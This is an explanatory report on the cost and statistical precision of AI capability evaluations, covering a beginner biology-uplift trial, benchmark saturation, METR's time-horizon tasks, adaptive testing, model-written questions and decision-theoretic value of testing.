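A poor setup usually makes the score on a capability evaluation too low. The evaluator learns that the model can do at least this well, but someone who spends weeks improving the prompts and tools may get more out of it, and a beginner may get less.

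### A laboratory trial with beginners

The hardest part of B to estimate is the gap between answering questions and helping someone do the work. The best evidence on this gap comes from a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, who worked without guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence.

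The researchers gave 76 participants internet access but no AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The researchers mainly compared how many people in each group completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

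Other results suggest the models helped a little. In the group with models, 69% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55% in the other group. A larger share of the group with models also reached each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

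OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting questions, yet beginners who could use it and other models rarely finished the core tasks. A score above the expert level doesn't mean that a beginner with the model can work like an expert.

Hong and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Experts write test questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. Participants may also have needed more practice at getting good answers from the models, though those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to do something by hand.

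### Bad advice or clumsy hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, found that the models had given participants bad advice, so hands-on skill may not have been the main obstacle. Before assembling any DNA, participants had to choose the right fragments from a list, which they could do on a computer. Sixty participants with access to models requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones.

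Many of them had requested several fragments, including wrong ones. Their notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the hands-on step may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% from the original count.

This makes the gap seem easier to measure than it first did, because a written test can check whether a model chooses the right fragments. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the mid-2025 models performed much worse on poorly written prompts. Another 200 questions in careful expert language would not have revealed that weakness, but questions as vague and incomplete as a beginner's request might have.

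Test designers have begun to change the kinds of items they use. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because existing benchmarks often use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may be less ambiguous than everyday results.

### What the trial can't show about 2026 models

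Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and expect that new trials could show a larger benefit. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of beginners with 2026 models. The estimate of 1.4 and its upper bound of 2.62 cannot be applied to these models. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results as a worst case.

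A trial also differs from a real attempt to make a weapon. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials in secret. Epoch AI points out that these advantages can make a trial overestimate what a model adds, while a short study of people with no strong motive can underestimate it.

Repeating the trial for every new model would be expensive. The 153 participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, for a total of about 22,600 hours. At an assumed $25 an hour, their pay alone would be about $566,000, roughly twice the price of 200 questions in the earlier example.

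A trial comparing people with and without models measures something much closer to the real concern than a question set does, but its sampling error is far larger. If 6.6% of people succeed without models, the trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

### Using written tests to rule out a capability

Written tests are more useful when a model does badly. Epoch AI argues that a low score on biology benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is very ambiguous. If an attacker would need help understanding why experiments failed, a model that can't explain the failures even when the question gives all the relevant details is unlikely to be much use in a laboratory.

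This argument depends on the test bringing out what the model can do. A weak prompt or a refusal can lower the score even when the model has the ability, which is why OpenAI counts refusals as successes. The questions must also cover tasks that an attacker couldn't easily do without the model. The trial suggests that experts can misjudge this. They expected beginners to find growing cells difficult, but more than half of the participants with only the internet managed it. A model's failure on every question about growing cells would therefore give little reassurance.

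More questions can still help show that a model is below a threshold, as they might have for Astra on ProtocolQA. But Astra scores far above OpenAI's thresholds on virology troubleshooting and TroubleshootingBench, and another thousand questions of either kind would not show how much a beginner could do with Astra's answers.

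## How questions lose information as models improve

The evaluator's 200 biology questions suit the model that scored 60% on them. A year or two later, a stronger model may answer 95% of them correctly, in which case they provide less information about that model than they did about the old one.

A question is most informative when a model has an even chance of answering it correctly. Its difficulty stays fixed while models improve, so each advance moves more questions away from that point.

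Suppose the ability of leading models rises by 1.5 units a year (an invented pace), and specialists write 200 independent questions, each with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty equal to the ability of today's best model.

| Years after writing | Best model's chance of passing | Information per question | Standard error of ability, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.149 | 0.18 |
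| 2 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.011 | 0.68 |

After one year, the evaluator would need 81 new questions at the new level to restore the original precision. Maintaining that precision would eventually take about 109 new questions a year, which would cost $151,000 at the earlier price of $1,389 each.

The information that one question provides over its whole life has a simple formula. If ability rises steadily by v units a month, then adding up the question's information over time gives

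a × (P at the end − P at the start) / v

where a is the question's discrimination and P is the best model's chance of passing it. If models improve twice as fast, v doubles and the question provides half as much information before it wears out.

The formula also favours questions that are too hard at first. A question that the best model has a 5% chance of passing can provide nearly twice as much information over its life as one that starts at 50%. But at the pace in the table, the harder question would take about two years to become most informative, which doesn't help an evaluator who must decide about a model this month.

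Sharply discriminating questions lose information fastest. At this pace, a question with a discrimination of 2 loses 82% of its information in the first year, compared with 40% for the questions in the table.

### Esposito and Zhang's model

Esposito and Zhang make this decline the centre of an economic model of benchmarks. In the notation used here, a question's power to separate the leading models is

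φ(b − θ) × (1 − z)

The function φ is largest when the question's difficulty b equals the leading models' ability θ. The exposure z runs from 0 to 1 and covers both contamination and developers tuning their models to a benchmark's format or scoring rule.

If φ is the information formula with a discrimination of 1, a new question with z at 0.4 gives 0.15 units of information, about as much as an uncontaminated question gives after a year in the table. Improvement and contamination can both raise scores, but contamination doesn't make a model better at biology. In Esposito and Zhang's model, contamination can also add a systematic error to the score, on top of the extra noise.

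They argue that contamination affects hard questions less, because specialists write them in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate. This is plausible for a private test, though they don't measure it. A famous public benchmark might well be an exception, because people discuss its hardest questions most.

The model then adds up the questions' separating power, with weights, to get the benchmark's validity B. The random noise in a score has variance σ²/B², where σ² is a constant. From one period to the next, B changes like this:

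next B = (1 − δ) × B + A

Here δ is the share of validity lost and A is what new questions add. Esposito and Zhang assume that δ rises with the models' capability and with exposure. In the table above, the questions lose 40% of their information in the first year and 70% of what remains in the second.

The equations show the direction of each factor's effect, but an evaluator couldn't use them to choose a number of questions because they overstate how much adding questions reduces noise. Doubling a set of independent, equally good questions halves the variance. In this model, if each question keeps its weight, doubling the set doubles B and cuts the noise variance to a quarter.

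### Do replacements become more expensive?

Questions must get harder to stay informative, so the cost of replacing them depends on how price varies with difficulty. Esposito and Zhang assume that each further step in difficulty adds more to the price than the one before. They reason that very few people can write the hardest questions, and that hiring thousands of less expert writers would mostly produce more easy and medium questions.

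They don't estimate this cost curve. Their evidence is the pay premium on the hardest tasks at micro1, which they call a "market trace" of rising replacement costs. But a gap between the top and bottom groups can't show whether cost rises linearly. Their difficulty score also combines a rating of the item, how long people took and how much their quality scores varied, none of which necessarily matches what is difficult for a leading model.

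The premium is also small compared with the other costs. Raising the writer's fee in the invented example by 28%, from $300 to $384, would increase the cost of each added question from $1,389 to about $1,620. A lower acceptance rate for very hard drafts could increase it much more, but the pay data don't show how often those drafts are accepted.

Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI says that benchmarks cost more to create as AI becomes able to do more impressive tasks. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the old way of building benchmarks no longer works. Those benchmarks used text-only tasks that had easily graded answers and that human experts could do within hours but models could not. Evaluators now have to give up at least one of these features, which usually takes more time and money.

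The same article describes an exception, a hard test that was cheap to make. Epoch AI's staff bought a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled the parts, and asked models to find the step in the instructions that first used each part. The best models scored about 40%, while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour. So a question that is easy to write can still be hard for models. This doesn't help the biology evaluator much, because the questions also have to test a skill that matters for making a weapon.

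AI tools could also lower the price. Adamczewski's rough guess is that they let him build benchmarks twice as fast. His colleague Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, says the slow part of collecting unsolved mathematics problems is thinking of suitable ones, which models don't do well.

In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that it had asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models may still save specialists some work by drafting individual questions, which is easier than designing a whole evaluation.

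### Sixty benchmarks compared

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined whether 60 text-only benchmarks could still separate the best models. For each benchmark, they took the gap between the first and fifth models' scores and divided it by the standard error of that gap. If the result is R, their saturation index is

exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. It was at least 0.7, which counts as high saturation, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 on 14 of those.

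The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. Benchmarks vary enormously in size, so they treat n questions as only √n to stop the largest from dominating. Suppose the first model scores 90% on 400 questions and the fifth scores 85%. The index is 0.79, which is high, if the 400 questions are counted as 20, but 0.01, near the bottom of the scale, if all 400 are counted.

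When the researchers used the full counts, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for estimating how many are saturated.

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, with high saturation in 42.9% of those released in the past 24 months and 54.5% of those over 60 months old. That trend was not statistically significant, although age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects when the researchers analysed all the properties together. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the saturation index uses the number of questions. Adding questions lets a benchmark detect smaller gaps between models but doesn't make its easy questions harder.

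The measured age trend may be weaker than the true one because of how the researchers chose benchmarks. They required reasonably current leaderboards, and benchmarks taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five such reports. A benchmark that saturated within months and then disappeared would probably not have qualified.

Benchmarks that experts put together were less saturated than others of similar age. This is weak evidence for paying specialists, because the groups differed in age, and teams that hire experts may also aim for harder questions or have more money. One of the study's examples of a durable benchmark was ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. In July 2026, ARC Prize, which runs it, published a verified score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the benchmark's first version.

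Keeping the test data private made no clear difference to saturation, but only four of the benchmarks were private. If 50% of public benchmarks saturated but only 25% of private ones did, at least two of four private benchmarks would still saturate about 26% of the time. A large benefit could therefore easily go undetected in a sample this small.

Keeping questions secret makes it less likely that a high-scoring model had already seen the answers. It doesn't stop models from improving, so the benchmark may still saturate just as soon.

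A correlational study like this can show that expert-made benchmarks are less saturated, but not that expert writing caused the difference. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify causes and call for studies that follow benchmarks over time. An evaluator could test for contamination by commissioning 200 questions, publishing a random half, and comparing later models' scores on the two halves. If scores rose much more on the published half, contamination or tuning would be the likely reason.

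### How long a benchmark lasts

When FrontierMath Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on its 50 research-level problems. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original problems and removed another seven after the first score. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, even a perfect model could have scored only 62% on the first version. The errors might then have made models appear to stall well below 100%.

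GPQA lasted longer. Burnham says it was created at the end of 2023 and saturated in the winter of 2025, about two years later. He credits the effort that went into it, since many experts reviewed each question and tried to answer questions outside their own fields. But experts also wrote and vetted the Tier 4 problems, so careful work doesn't guarantee that a question set will last. The two sets also cover different subjects and periods, and two cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered.

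Dividing the price of a question by its useful life gives a fairer cost than the price alone:

cost per informative question per month = cost per usable question / (months in use × average share of full information)

"Full information" means the information a question gives when its difficulty matches the best model's ability. The first three rows of the table use the invented pace of progress from above. The last two use the real lifetimes and generously assume that the questions stayed fully informative until the end. Every row uses the invented price of $1,389.

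| Case | Months in use | Average share of full information | Cost per informative question per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions ready at once | 24 | 60% | $96 |
| Models improve twice as fast | 24 | 33% | $174 |
| Questions take six months to prepare | 24 | 40% | $146 |
| GPQA's lifetime | 24 | 100% | $58 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4's lifetime | 14 | 100% | $99 |

A six-month delay raises the monthly cost by half, because the specialists wrote their questions to challenge a model that others have since overtaken. An extra round of review that catches more errors may therefore cost more than the reviewers' fees, since it also adds delay. Burnham suggests releasing a few of the harder questions early. If models can already answer them, the team can change its plans before paying for the rest.

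Sometimes the delay is so long that an item stops being informative before it is released. For MirrorCode, Adamczewski asked models to rebuild existing programs without seeing the original source code. Models had saturated many of the project's early tasks before the benchmark came out.

Those tasks were worthless by the formula, but Burnham argues that people learn something even from a benchmark that is saturated on release, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. The biology evaluator might agree, since a new model that answers nearly every question on a set where experts score 55% has clearly reached the expert level that triggers the safeguards. The set is too easy only for measuring how far above the experts the model is, or for finding out which of two such models is better.

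### METR's shortage of long tasks

The 201st biology question adds little to 200 similar ones, but METR has stood to learn much more from each added task. It estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the task length, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success.

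METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so it needs tasks close to a model's horizon to estimate that horizon well. In its February progress report, METR (2026) noted that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less and said that much longer ones were needed. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, only 5 of its 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR estimated the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

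The interval for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 was even wider, from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that this model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. With too few failures on long tasks, METR could not put a firm upper limit on what the model could do.

Suppose a model passes 50% of 16-hour tasks, 73% of 8-hour tasks, 88% of 4-hour tasks and 98% of one-hour tasks. These invented rates follow the formula for a discrimination of 1, if each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty. One more 16-hour task would then add as much information as 14 more one-hour tasks.

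Timing three people who successfully complete the 16-hour task would cost $7,200 at $150 an hour, while timing three on each of 14 one-hour tasks would cost $6,300. The $900 saving is small, and METR would have to design, build and check 13 more tasks.

When suitable tasks are scarce, the results also depend more on the method. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on those for earlier models. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates, and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55% when METR (2026) moved to its Time Horizon 1.1 suite in January.

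METR has since changed the tasks it uses. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, it ran only five, including a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, an AI research competition (METR, 2026). In a speedrun, a model can keep improving its result after it beats a human's, so the task can stay informative for longer than a pass-or-fail task.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, the update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand,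 so they deserve some caution.

If that pace continued, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year. By then, a task that matches the model's level today would provide only about 13% as much information, assuming the same invented relationship between task length and success. METR would need tasks of about 400 hours instead of 40, and the cost of timing three people who complete each one would rise from $18,000 to $180,000.

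Esposito and Zhang's assumption about rising costs holds for tasks like these, because each doubling of length is one step up in difficulty and doubles the cost of timing people. An evaluator can avoid that cost by asking experts to estimate how long a task would take, as METR already does for some tasks. But if experts tend to overestimate the time for very long tasks, the model's horizon will come out too high as well, and adding more tasks with the same kind of estimate won't correct it.

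## Getting more information without writing more questions

Specialists' time is the main expense in both the biology evaluator's 200 additional questions, which cost $278,000, and METR's timings of people on long tasks. To use less of it, evaluators can run only the most informative questions, have a model write new ones, build tasks that get harder as models improve, or rely on judges who already grade the same kind of work.

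### Scoring a model on part of a set

Models that pass one question in a large benchmark tend to pass many others, so an evaluator can predict most of a model's results from a few. One method uses earlier models' answers to the full set to estimate each question's difficulty. The evaluator then runs the new model on a small, varied selection of questions to estimate its ability, and uses that ability and the estimated difficulties to calculate its chance of passing each remaining question. Averaging those chances with the actual results gives a predicted score for the full set.

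The best-known early example is tinyBenchmarks, from 2024. It cut MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. For a model that scores 60% on the full test, the score on 100 randomly chosen questions would typically be off by about 4 points. If the 2% is an average error in percentage points, a random sample would need about 380 questions to match it.

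That error is the distance between the subset's score and the full score, which is very precise with 14,000 questions. The biology evaluator's full score has a standard error of 3.5 points, so a subset that typically came within 2 points of it would have a total error of about 4 points. Choosing a subset therefore can't make up for having too few questions.

Selecting questions carefully may also matter less than it seems. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Taking a random sample of questions and predicting the missing scores with a regression beat most of the more elaborate methods. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) also finds that random subsets often work well, but that results are unstable from one draw to the next.

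More seriously, all 11 methods work best when the new model resembles the earlier ones, and their predictions became much worse for models stronger than those they were based on. Zhang and colleagues designed a method that still beat the plain average of a random sample, but only modestly. They conclude that prediction fails "just when it is most needed". Evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities nearly always face this problem, because the model that matters is the newest one.

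A new model may fail different questions from its predecessors. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) proposes running each new model on a small shared set first, finding the earlier models that answered most like it, and using them to choose its remaining questions. With 20 to 40 questions in total, this cut the average error by about 31% compared with giving every model the same subset. The method can't help much with a model that resembles none of the earlier ones.

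### Choosing each question in turn

In adaptive testing, the evaluator uses a model's answers so far to choose the next question. For Fluid Benchmarking, Hofmann and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 models. To test a new model, the program estimates its ability, asks the question that gives the most Fisher information at that level, updates the estimate and repeats. A correct answer usually leads to a harder question.

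They tested this on six open models at many points during training. To see whether a result held beyond one benchmark, they used it to predict the model's rank on another benchmark of the same skill. The table shows how many places off the predictions were on average.

| Questions | Random questions, share correct | Random questions, estimated ability | Adaptive questions, estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
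| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

With 100 questions, most of the improvement came from estimating ability instead of counting correct answers. This scoring method requires no extra questions or runs, so an evaluator could apply it to answers already collected. Choosing questions adaptively helped most when there were very few of them.

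Adaptive testing also avoided faulty questions. On MMLU, random sets of 100 questions contained an average of 0.75 with a wrong official answer, compared with 0.01 for adaptive sets. Faulty questions tend to be poor at distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones, so the program rarely picks them.

Truong and colleagues studied adaptive testing on 22 benchmarks, using question difficulties estimated from 172 models' answers. To reach a reliability of 95%, adaptive testing needed an average of 53% fewer questions than random selection, and up to 86% fewer. They simulated the test-takers, giving each a single level of ability. Real models have uneven strengths, so the savings would probably be smaller.

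The size of the question bank mattered too. On AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, adaptive testing reached the target after 31 questions when it could choose from over 5,000. With a much smaller bank, it had not reached the target after 31 questions because it often had no question of the right difficulty left.

### Savings on running, not writing

These methods choose among questions that are already written. At 10 cents an attempt, running the evaluator's 200 questions ten times costs $200 per model. Cutting that by 53% saves $106 per model, so the evaluator would have to test more than 2,600 models to save enough for another 200 questions. Adaptive testing may even increase the writing needed, since it works best with a large bank of questions.

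It also needs many models' answers to each question, which a company with a private biology test rarely has. Truong and colleagues reduce this need by predicting a question's difficulty from its text. They trained a simple formula on the questions in their 22 benchmarks, and its predictions worked nearly as well as difficulties estimated from models' answers. An evaluator might use such a formula to discard easy drafts before paying reviewers, but a formula trained on general benchmarks may poorly predict the difficulty of virology questions.

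Most methods also need all the models to have answered the same questions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) addresses this by comparing models using the text of whatever answers they have given. For a hazardous subject, this would mean storing and sharing the answers themselves, which are more sensitive than marks.

Better data wouldn't remove the problem with testing the newest models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no earlier model solved all get the same maximum difficulty. When a stronger model arrives, the program quickly moves to those questions but can't rank them by difficulty.

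### Why agent tasks are harder to cut

Tasks for AI agents cost more to run than simple questions, so removing each one would save more money. But *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that evaluators can cut the number of agent tasks only by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while keeping models in nearly the same order, compared with a factor of 100 to 200 for older question-and-answer tests. There is no general way to cut the cost of tests in which a model has to train other models.

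*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives two reasons why agent benchmarks may be harder to shorten. They often have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, so there is less repetition to remove. Results also depend on the scaffold, so a subset of tasks chosen with one scaffold may work less well with another.

On eight benchmarks, Ndzomga tested a rule of keeping only the tasks that earlier agents had passed 30% to 70% of the time. Even when an agent has a 30% or 70% chance of passing a task, the task gives 84% of the maximum information. The rule was usable on seven of the benchmarks, where it removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. On Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web tasks, it saved about $189 of the $276 that a typical run costs.

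The rule kept agents in nearly the right order, but predicting their scores was harder. The best selection methods explained about 90% of the variation in full scores when the new agent used a familiar scaffold, and 65% when the scaffold was new. Even with new scaffolds, they ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly.

Ndzomga argues that most leaderboard users need rankings, but a safeguards policy with a fixed threshold requires a score. The evaluator could recalculate the experts' score on the same subset if someone had recorded their results on each task. That comparison might still be unfair, because the rule selects tasks by how hard they are for models, and people may find different tasks hard.

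A subset of questions that reproduces the full ranking doesn't make that ranking more reliable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well models' rankings agreed between scaffolds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.151 on Online Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577). A third of the Mind2Web tasks might therefore give the same ranking as all 300, but that ranking might change with a different scaffold.

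The rule works only after at least five to ten agents have attempted every task, and it is stable only after about 15 have. SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, had only 4 of its 65 tasks in the right range. A large jump in capability can also make the chosen tasks too easy, and then the evaluator has to run the whole set again.

### Questions written by models

If a model could write good questions, evaluators would save money on writing them as well as on running them. Wan and colleagues produced at least 50 questions for each of 43 occupations for under $1,000, or less than 50 cents per question. They estimate that GDPval cost at least $500,000.

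Asking a model directly for questions gave poor results, so Wan and colleagues had GPT-5-mini play a worker in each occupation. An imaginary interviewer asked the worker for an example of a chatbot request that had saved almost all the time a task would take. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, checked whether someone in that job would do such work and whether the request contained enough information to answer. If the request failed, GPT-5-mini tried again with a less ambitious one. Wan and colleagues describe no other check on the synthetic questions.

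These questions are also cheap because they have no expert-written answers. An LLM judge picks the better of two responses, one from the model being tested and one from o3-mini, but the biology evaluator needs to know whether an answer is correct. A model that shares a mistake with o3-mini and the judge could do well on such a test.

Wan and colleagues compared ten models' scores on the synthetic questions with their GDPval scores in the same occupations. The average rank correlation was 0.67, so the two tests would order roughly three-quarters of model pairs the same way. The true agreement may be higher, because GDPval has only 30 tasks per occupation and its scores are noisy. But Wan and colleagues consider GDPval's data better, partly because its tasks require finished work such as a legal brief.

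Truong and colleagues trained a model to write questions of a chosen difficulty. It produced 64 candidates at a time and kept the one whose predicted difficulty was closest to the target. The predictions came from the same formula that guided the training, so a close match doesn't prove that the questions would be that hard for real models.

Truong and colleagues ran real models on two generated sets of 1,000 questions in the style of AIR-Bench. For eight models not used in the calibration, ability estimates from the generated and original questions correlated at 0.81. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.96. AIR-Bench is also an easy case, because its questions test whether a model refuses, so nobody has to work out a technical answer. Even so, Truong and colleagues want human experts to review the generated questions.

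Neither result shows how well model-written questions would work in biology or cybersecurity. To find out, an evaluator could mix them with expert-written ones and have specialists review both without knowing which was which. The evaluator could then give the accepted questions to the same models to see whether the two kinds were equally hard and how much their results overlapped.

A model writing questions can't be trusted to supply the answers to those it can't solve. It could start from a known answer, for instance by inserting a mistake into a published protocol, but the mistake may not resemble a real one, as with ProtocolQA. Much of the knowledge the virology test measures was never written down, so the model may not have learned it.

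Questions drafted by a model still have to be reviewed, even if the drafts are free. In the invented example, an expert-written question costs $1,389, including $200 of review per draft. If a model's drafts cost $1 each and the accepted ones had the same error rate as expert-written questions, using the model would be cheaper as long as reviewers accepted more than 16% of its drafts. But because no specialist wrote the answer, a reviewer might have to solve the problem from scratch. If that raised the cost of review to $500 per draft, reviewers would have to accept more than 40% of the model's drafts, which is the share of experts' drafts they accept.

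Having a model write variants of good questions has a similar problem. Suppose it makes three variants of each of the evaluator's 200 questions, and results on versions of the same question are correlated at 0.74, as Qiu found for school mathematics. If the original questions are independent, the 800 questions would be worth about 248 independent ones, a gain of only 48. A program can recalculate the answer to a school mathematics question when a number changes, but in biology, a changed temperature or cell type might change the answer in ways that only a specialist would notice. Reviewing all 600 variants at $200 each would cost $120,000, or nearly $2,500 for each independent question gained.

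### Tasks that grow with the models

For some tasks, evaluators can raise the difficulty without changing the setup. Epoch AI and METR are trying to do this for software with MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs. In an interview published by Epoch AI, Adamczewski says the model gets a program's documentation and a working copy that it can run but not read.

The original program supplies the correct output for any input, so nobody has to write an answer key. The developers make a task harder by choosing a larger program. Existing programs range from ten-line tools to the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines.

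Adamczewski recorded the interview before the benchmark's release, when its largest tasks were programs of roughly 100,000 lines. The best models had not finished the hardest of these, even with up to about a billion tokens (short pieces of text) per run. They could rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines that converts Markdown, a simple formatting language. Adamczewski guessed that an experienced engineer would need several weeks to do this without AI, but nobody had timed one.

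The number of lines in a program is only a rough guide to the task's difficulty. A model may have seen a public program's source code in training, and few real projects have specifications as exact as a working copy of the finished product. These tasks also shift the cost from writing questions to running the model. At an assumed $2 per million tokens, a billion-token attempt would cost $2,000, which is more than a usable question costs in the invented example.

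Tasks with no maximum score, like METR's speedrun, are another way to keep measuring models as they improve. Epoch AI gives the example of AlgoTune, which measures how much a model can speed up numerical programs. A program must be able to measure the result of such tasks, which is much easier to arrange in computing than in a laboratory.

AI can also help people build tests. Adamczewski's figure of a twofold speed-up was a guess about a software engineer's work. He said he was uncertain about it and noted METR's finding that people are bad at estimating such speed-ups. If AI halved the specialist's $300 drafting fee in the invented example but left review unchanged, an added question would cost $972 instead of $1,389. The 30% saving would be useful, but much smaller than the 99% one might infer from Wan and colleagues' figures.

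Review can also limit how fast a project grows. Many mathematicians can contribute to Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems at the same time, but Burnham reviews every problem himself.

### Borrowing judges

People already judge one another's work in competitions, journals and courts. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI systems' solutions by the same criteria they used for the human contestants. Epoch AI describes this as building on grading methods that people had refined over decades. The evaluators got expert graders and human results for comparison without having to organise either.

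Epoch AI suggests extending the idea to short-story contests, law review articles and prizes for machine-learning papers. These would test long, open-ended work that a program can't mark. But each event provides very little data, and the evaluator can't choose when it happens. The olympiad, for example, has only six problems. If judges marked them right or wrong, a score near 60% would have a standard error of 20 percentage points, and partial marks would reduce that only somewhat.

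A live hacking competition would suit a cybersecurity evaluator better. It offers many automatically scored tasks and human results for comparison. A model also can't have read the solutions, because nobody has published them yet, though this advantage is lost after the event. The organisers would have to agree, and the tasks would test whatever skills they had chosen.

### Hazardous answers and laboratory checks

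Cybersecurity evaluators can use most of these substitutes, because a program can often check whether an attack worked without anyone publishing the method. They can also make a simulated network larger as models improve, though people still have to design how its machines connect.

In biology, subsets and adaptive tests are easy to keep secret because the evaluator can run them without showing the questions to outsiders. They also expose each model to fewer questions, but an adaptive test tends to reuse the most informative ones, so those are the most likely to leak. NIST's programme could ease the shortage of data by giving contributors every model's score on every question.

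Models are a poor main source of questions about hazardous biology. Commercial models may refuse to write them, and a model without safeguards would produce the information the evaluator wants to contain. Some answers can only be confirmed by experiment, and nobody should run the most dangerous of those experiments.

A safer use of a model is to have it reword questions that specialists have already checked, so that they read like a beginner's vague requests. A reviewer would only need to confirm that the original answers still apply. The reworded questions would add little precision, but they would show whether the tested model's score depends on expert phrasing.

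Evaluators could build tasks that increase in size for the parts of biology that people do on a computer, such as choosing the DNA fragments in Active Site's trial. If the sequence were harmless, a program could probably check the chosen fragments, and adding more fragments would make the task harder. The program couldn't check lab work, such as whether someone had kept the cells alive.

For the laboratory work itself, past experiments are the closest thing to a ready-made way to check answers. If scientists found out why a harmless procedure failed and then made it work, the evaluator can confirm the answer without paying for a new trial. Specialists still have to turn the records of such experiments into questions, but the records could make the answers cheaper to check.

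## Weighing the cost of more questions against their value

An evaluator should keep adding questions as long as the next one improves the decision, on average, by more than it costs. Applying this rule requires a dollar value for precision, which comes entirely from the decisions that a more precise score might change.

### When a test is worth paying for

The standard method comes from *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* by Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), who complained that statisticians regarded conventional cut-offs such as 95% with "superstitious awe". The value of a result is how much it improves the evaluator's choice, so a 95% interval that lies just above a threshold has no value in itself.

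They called this improvement the expected value of sample information:

value of a test = average payoff from choosing after the result − expected payoff from choosing now

The average covers every result the test might give, weighted by its probability, and assumes that the evaluator makes the best choice each time. Subtracting the cost of the test gives its expected net gain.

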